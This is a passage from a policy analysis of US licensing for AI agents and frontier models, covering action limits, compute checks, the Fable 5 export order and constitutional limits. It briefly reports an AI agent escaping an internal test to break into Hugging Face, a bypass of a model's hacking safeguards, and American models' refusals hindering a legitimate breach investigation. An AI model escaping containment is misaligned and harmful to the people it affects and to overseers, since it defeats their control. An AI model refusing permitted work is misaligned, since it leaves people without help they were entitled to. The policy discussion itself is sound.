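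Osogami would instead regulate how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person. An applicant would submit:

- the actions that the agent may take on its own
- the maximum number in a row, and how the applicant counts them
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe

The authority could allow sequences of *T* actions once it had enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. The count could include only actions with effects outside the agent, such as sending an email or placing an order. If several agents worked together, their actions would count towards one total.

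This rule applies equally to small and large models, and an official can check it from logs. The evidence is harder to get because an agent with 20 permitted actions has 3.2 million possible sequences of five and more than 10 trillion of ten, so a tester can only try a sample. The rule also depends on the assumption that one more action adds little risk, but the extra action might be the one that sends the money. If the kitchenware wholesaler's agent can pay any amount from the firm's account, it can empty the account in a single action.

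Osogami calls the proposal a baseline for further research and accepts that it would slow the spread of autonomous agents. The proposal does not yet address agents that collaborate without anyone arranging it. Osogami also suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut itself down, but it would be safer to leave the counting and the shutdown to the software that carries out the agent's actions.

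The content of a sequence probably matters more than its length. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent's path as a series of steps, each with a type, an input and an output. With such records, an operator's software could stop an agent from emailing outsiders after it has read customers' bank details, while allowing either action alone. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a legal ceiling on an agent's overall "agency level", which would first require a reliable way to measure it.

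The number of outside actions an agent may take without approval might be useful for deciding who needs a licence. A law could require one for any agent allowed more than, say, 100 such actions, regardless of how its developer trained it.

### The breach that began in a test

The OpenAI agent that escaped from an internal test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face used the already public GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, according to Fortune (2026).

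OpenAI (2026) later described the unreleased model as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release, so a rule requiring approval before release would not have covered it. A rule for models offered to outside customers would also have missed it, and the AI Kill Switch Act has the same gap. Approval of GPT-5.6 Sol would have made little difference, because OpenAI had left safeguards off for the test. An operator licence would have helped only if the law treated a developer testing its own model as an operator.

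The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and would require developers to report incidents, including loss of control, but those reports would come after the damage. To prevent a similar breach, a verifier would have to examine how the developer isolates its tests, and do so before the tests start.

Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators ask how much of a developer's research is done by AI without human review. Participation would remain voluntary, according to MeriTalk, so a developer could avoid the questions by declining to take part.

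Legislators have a good reason to exempt tests. Testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and they might stop looking for it if every discovery counted as an offence. The exemption should end when the agent reaches a computer outside the test. A law could also require anyone, including the developer, to get permission before giving a model with strong hacking skills a route to outside networks.

### Models that anyone can download

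A developer can't recall published weights and doesn't know who uses them, so officials have to act before publication. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's testing requirement would apply before then because, as Biometric Update points out, the bill counts open-source release as deployment.

The danger from unlicensed copies depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap on a common index of ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

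The gap is wider in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the leading open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the overall gap for Chinese models could grow to nine months, because Chinese developers have less access to rented chips and American companies have made distillation harder. All these figures compare public models, and the leading developers have stronger unreleased ones.

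A model that is six months behind can still do damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

Operator licences can reach some users of open-weight models. If the wholesaler downloads Kimi to run its purchasing agent, it still has an address, a bank account and suppliers who may ask for a licence. A criminal group that downloads the same model won't apply for one.

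### Foreign developers and operators

A foreign developer that sells to American customers could lose that market if it ignores American law. A foreign developer that only publishes model weights may have nothing to lose. Someone abroad who uses an agent to defraud American suppliers is as hard to punish as any other foreign fraudster.

Restrictions at home may also push customers towards foreign models, as five Democratic senators argued in an August 2026 letter released by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026). The June export order against Anthropic covered only foreign nationals, but the company disabled two models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The senators point out that the share price of a blacklisted Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the order. They also say the company breached in July had to investigate with a Chinese model because refusals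 by American models hindered the work.

Neither example is strong evidence about licensing, because share prices move for many reasons and the refusals came from the developers' own safeguards. The senators suspect, however, that developers are overreacting to unpredictable officials.

Price seems to be a stronger reason to switch. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish-language version of a Bloomberg Businessweek report, describes a test in which several models built the same online coffee shop. Building it cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3. Polsia, an American start-up whose agents do work for other companies, cut its AI spending from $1 million to $100,000 a month by moving most of that work to a Chinese model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost weren't a problem.

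If a licence added 10% to Fable's price, the coffee shop would cost $53.89. A customer willing to pay four times Kimi's price would probably pay that too. A sudden shutdown is different because it stops the customer's agents. The senators' argument is therefore strong against unexplained emergency orders but much weaker against a licence with published rules and advance notice. The senators themselves asked for a statutory framework, and one of them, Adam Schiff, introduced the MONITOR Act four months later.

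A broader version of the argument is that the United States must increase its lead over China before it regulates. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a defined target, the argument can be used to postpone regulation indefinitely, even though Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones over the past year.

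### Checks by computing suppliers

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, and many companies rent theirs from data centres. A government can make the data centres identify their customers and turn away those without a licence, which doesn't require anyone to judge an agent's goals.

The United States already uses suppliers this way against China. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is the power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one when the threshold is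 applied.

Suppliers have to ask a data centre who its customers are. If the data centre won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The companies that have the information therefore bear the consequences of withholding it.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes a broader scheme with three licences:

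- a training licence for developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations
- a compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which would have to track their hardware and check customers' identities
- an application licence for developers that build products on a licensed model

The wholesaler might need an application licence if it built its own purchasing agent. The American version of ControlAI's plan would require applicants to declare the purpose and sector, and would automatically approve applications similar to existing ones if they added no significant abilities. Access to a bank account might not count as a new ability, though it greatly increases the harm the agent can do. The plan would also ban some conduct by models of any size, such as escaping from their environment, but officials could enforce the ban only if they discovered the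 conduct.

The table compares the compute licence with the November rule and with S.5616, a lapsed bill in the U.S. Congress whose definition of a covered data centre started at 10^20 operations a second. Its figures are based on the assumption that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in training. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter, a copy needs at least 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

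| Threshold | Approximate number of chips | Time to train a model with 10^26 operations | Copies of Ergo they could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's compute licence | 100 | 79 years | 7 |
| November 2026 rule | 750 | 11 years | 53 |
| S.5616 | 100,000 | 29 days | 7,100 |

A company below either of the first two thresholds couldn't realistically train a frontier model, but it could run a small team of capable agents. It could also rent 700 chips at each of ten separate sites and run copies of an agent there, since the copies can work independently. Training across the sites, by contrast, requires links between them, which the November rule counts.

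Lower thresholds would catch more agents but would greatly reduce privacy and add a lot of paperwork. One copy of Ergo needs 14 chips, which cost $28 an hour at $2 per chip, so a threshold low enough to catch it would make cloud companies check many ordinary small businesses. An identity check shows who is renting the chips but not what they are for, and the named customer may be a front. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, helped provide restricted chips to China. Companies that own their chips avoid cloud checks, so chip sellers would need to check their customers too.

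### Licensing only the largest firms

The best argument for licensing only the largest developers is that they usually reach a dangerous ability first. Licensing about five firms could keep that ability under control until open-weight models catch up, which would give defenders time to fix software flaws. If software makers fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month that a new model can exploit, they will have fixed 39% after three months and 68% after seven. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview to give defenders such a head start.

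Critics can reply that three to seven months is a very short lead, and that some defences take longer. Software makers can send out a fix in days, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. A slow review could also use up the lead. If open-weight models are 93 days behind and officials spend 60 days on a review, the approved model reaches the public only about a month before an unlicensed equivalent. The lead would shrink less if open-weight developers depend on distilling the released model, because the review would then delay them too.

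Strict conditions may also drive the worst customers to unlicensed models, as in the example of the 90 operators. This objection applies much more to deliberate misuse than to accidents. A fraudster whom OpenAI turns away can download Kimi. But the breach of Hugging Face was an accident, and if a licence had made OpenAI isolate its test properly, another company would not have caused the breach instead.

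Licensing the largest firms is therefore worthwhile even if no one else is licensed, provided the licence covers internal use. Its rules on containment will keep their value as open-weight models improve, though the rules on customers will become somewhat less useful.

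## Government discretion and its legal limits

Licensing a few large developers gives a few officials power over some of the world's most valuable companies. These companies face a problem like the regulator's, because they can't verify the officials' competence or intentions. An official who refuses to approve a model may have found a real danger, misunderstood a test or wanted to punish its developer, and outsiders may be unable to tell which.

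Weak tests make this problem worse by leaving more applications to officials' discretion. If tests clearly settle 90 of 100 applications, officials can use their own judgement, or do favours, in only ten, but if tests settle 20, they can do so in 80.

Bias would also be hard to prove from the decisions alone. Suppose an honest official refuses 10% of all models, while a biased one refuses 40% of the models from a company the president dislikes. If that company submits four models a year, the honest official will refuse at least two of them in about 5% of years, and the biased official in about 52%. If two refusals in a year are treated as suspicious, the biased official would still go unnoticed in nearly half of all years.

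### Executive Order 14409

On 21 May 2026, President Trump declined to sign an order on frontier models because he feared it would hinder the American lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. He signed a version on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test.

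Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. But it expressly preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and it gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

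The America First Policy Institute, which supports the order, thinks it standardises what companies already did, such as OpenAI's programme giving trusted defenders early access. A contributor to Just Security, a law and policy website, welcomed the government's test of hacking ability but thought the review should have been compulsory.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' copy of a Bloomberg report, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

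The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping hackers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. An unnamed White House official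 called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed only minor vulnerabilities. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same ones. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating an attack on one vulnerability. Every other model that Anthropic tested, at least eight, could do the same.

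If those tests are right, the government stopped one model for an ability that it left available in other models. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government may have had secret evidence. Officials may also have reasoned that one hole in the safeguards made others more likely.

The government's motives are just as hard to judge. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and the two were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Even so, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a highly critical analysis from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that the restrictions may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them.

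Even if the danger justified a short suspension on weak evidence, Anthropic didn't know what it had to prove to end the suspension. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

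By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, mentioned an evaluation of "diversion risks", or the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. According to the Atlantic Council, he wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. These promises resemble licence conditions, but the two sides negotiated them in private, so the next developer can't know what it would have to offer.

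### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

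OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer. When a company gives in to a request, there is also no formal decision to challenge in court.

American courts have dealt with this kind of informal pressure before. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of books it considered objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. One distributor stopped selling the books. The publishers sued, and in 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission's "advice" was unlawful censorship. An AI company could use this precedent only if a court treated its model as speech.

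The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, while those not invited did not learn its contents. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the government would store models in high-security facilities, limit which employees can use them and log their access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

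In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, notes that outsiders still don't know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

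*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, reached the same conclusion in June, so the description isn't only partisan. The description fits in practice, since officials delayed one release and stopped another. But a proper licensing law would make the test and the grounds for refusal public, and officials have published neither.

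The White House declined to comment on the secrecy when Axios asked (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, since foreign spies could learn from them which abilities worry American officials most. That risk doesn't explain why the deadlines, the appeals process or the rules for choosing partners should be secret.

### Which law allows it

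A president can forbid a company to sell its product only with authority from a statute or the Constitution. Another contributor to Just Security argues that courts would quickly block mandatory permits under the June order because it cites no statute that could support them.

Lutnick's letter cited two legal authorities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets officials privately inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

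The first difficulty is that Lutnick's letter was broader than the regulation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulation concerns military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including Russia and China. The letter covered foreigners from every country and named no military use.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department explained that potential access to technology isn't a release.

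The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, using only its answers. But engineers can also reconstruct source code, with difficulty, from a compiled program, and the regulations don't treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that some answers, such as instructions for a cyber attack, could themselves be controlled technology. He found the government's authority plausible, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, written afterwards, points out that Lutnick restricted the models and not particular answers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law was enough.

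In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress from both parties also asked whether the department had followed the statute's process of public notice and interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

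One company challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the judge with nothing to decide. Officials can therefore use a legally doubtful power for a few weeks and avoid a court ruling on it.

### Questions too big for an old statute

Under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from reorganising electricity generation under an old clause in the Clean Air Act. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the doctrine would require Congress to pass a new law before any agency could license frontier AI.

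This is probably right for a permanent scheme that covers every frontier developer. It is less clearly right for an order that stops one company's models for 19 days. Officials could build a licensing system from such orders without any single order appearing to raise a major question.

The doctrine may also be weaker in matters of national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied it there. In February 2026 the Court ruled that an emergency powers law did not authorise President Trump's tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. A statute that clearly grants the power, as the MONITOR Act would, avoids the dispute.

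Mark and Scher also worry that the usual process for writing regulations may be too slow for AI. Congress could put the basic duties and the appeals process in the statute and let the agency change its tests quickly.

### Code, weights and answers as speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before anyone hears it. Requiring a licence to release a model could be a prior restraint if the model counts as speech.

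Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's training code, because engineers read it and use it to share ideas, but probably doesn't protect the weights, which give instructions to a machine.

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, needed the State Department's permission to publish an encryption program. He argued that the program's source code was protected speech, and a federal court agreed. An appeals court also agreed in 1999, though it did not extend this protection to the machine-readable version. But the appeals court withdrew its opinion in order to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the decision doesn't bind other courts.

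Lawyers disagree about how much the First Amendment protects model weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* supports restrictions on weights because the restrictions target what the weights do, and weights generally express nothing. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models are made from expression and produce it, so they have a good claim to the strongest First Amendment protection.

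Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects text a person produces with a model, much as it protects words typed on a keyboard. Salib (2024) disagrees, arguing that an AI's answer is no more the asker's speech than another person's answer would be. But Salib accepts that the First Amendment gives some weaker protection to tools that help people speak.

This dispute matters less for agents than for chatbots. When the kitchenware wholesaler's agent pays an invoice or logs in to a supplier's computer, it is hard to see the action as anyone's speech. Requiring a licence to let agents move money should therefore be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge, but requiring one to publish model weights would be much less safe.

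Whether a refusal is lawful also depends on what the test screens for. If officials refuse a model because it will write instructions for a biological weapon, a court may decide that they are restricting particular content. They would then have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which Mark and Scher think they could do. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups even peaceful skills, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. Officials would almost certainly lose if they refused a model because it criticises the president.

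Mark and Scher explain that even when a government may license speech, courts usually require it to set clear standards, decide promptly, allow access to a judge, and bear the burden of justifying a refusal. The June order to Anthropic had no published standard and no deadline, and officials gave no justification that a judge could test.

The last requirement could conflict with a law that makes developers prove their models safe. Congress could make the developer prove safety to the regulator but require the government to defend a refusal in court. Some courts might demand less, since in 1990 three Supreme Court justices thought a business that needs a licence to operate has enough reason to go to court itself.

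*Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, by Mark and Scher, is probably right that a careful licensing law would survive a constitutional challenge, though nobody can be sure until a court rules on whether model weights are speech. MIRI, which published the paper on its site, calls it a starting point and says the topic lies outside its team's expertise. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme whether or not weights are speech. This is good advice because they also make it harder to refuse a licence for political reasons.

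### Notice and a hearing

The Constitution also forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to reply. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk negligible for a licensing scheme, provided the law makes clear when a developer becomes entitled to its licence. They analyse the risk under the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states, but the Fifth Amendment places a similar duty on the federal government.

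The government seems to have more discretion to refuse an applicant that has never held a licence than to stop a company whose model is already on sale. Courts weigh the company's loss, the chance of a mistake and the government's need to act quickly. In an emergency, officials can stop the model first and hold the hearing afterwards, but they generally can't skip the hearing.

National security doesn't remove this duty. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but didn't have to disclose the classified evidence. Anthropic could have made a similar argument in June, since it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass.

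Export law makes this kind of challenge harder. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the general law on administrative procedure, including the usual right to court review. A company can still argue that officials broke the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, but not merely that their decision was unreasonable.

### Safeguards against arbitrary refusal

A new statute could restore ordinary court review and add other safeguards. Each one costs some speed or secrecy.

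| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | Cost in speed or secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Inventing a new reason for each company | Developers and spies learn what officials look for |
| Written reasons | Treating similar models differently | Hours or days of drafting, and some disclosure |
| Deadlines | Refusing by never deciding | Rushed reviews |
| Judicial review | Acting without evidence or legal authority | Days or weeks, and disclosure to a judge |
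| Independent commissioners | Taking orders from the president | Time to meet and vote, and more people who know secrets |
| Protected secrets | Passing a company's secrets to its competitors | Slower testing, and less public scrutiny |

Officials can publish the standard while keeping the test questions secret, as schools do with exams. Anthropic proposed one such standard after the dispute over Fable 5. It would rate a bypass by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Officials should be wary of a scale designed by the companies they regulate. Still, if they had published a similar one, they would have had to explain how much new ability the Amazon technique gave anyone when weaker models could do the same things.

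If officials had to give written reasons for each licensing decision, a judge or a competitor could compare one decision with the next. In an emergency, officials could order a stop immediately and send the reasons within two days, with sensitive facts in a secret annex. Officials can still write a respectable reason for a politically motivated decision, so written reasons work best when published criteria limit which reasons officials can give.

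A deadline is most useful when an agency is deciding whether to lift a restriction. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", so Anthropic could not point to a date by which he had to act. A deadline for approving a new model is riskier, because an overworked agency might let a dangerous one through.

Court review may be too slow to help a company that loses money every day it waits. If a delay costs a developer $10 million a day and a lawsuit takes 60 days, the developer will lose $600 million even if it is certain to win, and it usually can't recover that money from the government. It would do better to accept any demand that costs it less than $600 million. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could use this kind of leverage to extract concessions that restrict free speech.

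Faster court review would reduce officials' leverage. If the court had to decide within ten days, the most officials could extract this way would fall to $100 million. Judges can examine secret evidence in private, as they do when the government asks to wiretap suspected spies. But the company can't answer evidence it hasn't seen, so a lawyer with a security clearance should be allowed to argue its side.

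Having several commissioners guards against improper presidential influence only if they act independently. Suppose a president could improperly influence any one official 30% of the time. If five commissioners voted and each gave in or resisted independently, the president would win a majority only 16% of the time. If fear for their jobs made all five give in or resist together, the figure would still be 30%. The review that Axios describes has this weakness because all the officials who take part work for the same president.

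American law has traditionally protected some commissioners from dismissal without good cause. President Trump has dismissed several anyway, and the Supreme Court has let such dismissals take effect, so an AI statute shouldn't rely on that protection alone. It could also reserve seats for both parties and require the commission to publish dissents. Published dissents would at least leave a public warning if a commissioner were outvoted or dismissed.

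Companies need their secrets protected because reviewers may see an unreleased model worth billions. The June order requires confidentiality and precautions against disloyal insiders, and access logs would help trace a leak. But the same secrecy could hide favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines officials choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. An inspector outside the agency, or a congressional committee with members from both parties, could check the list of partners and the access logs without publishing them.

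The think tank also suggests letting Congress override a decision to restrict a model. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, however, Congress can generally reverse an official's decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Lifting a restriction the president had imposed would therefore take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Having restrictions expire after 14 days unless a judge extends them would protect the company without a vote in Congress.
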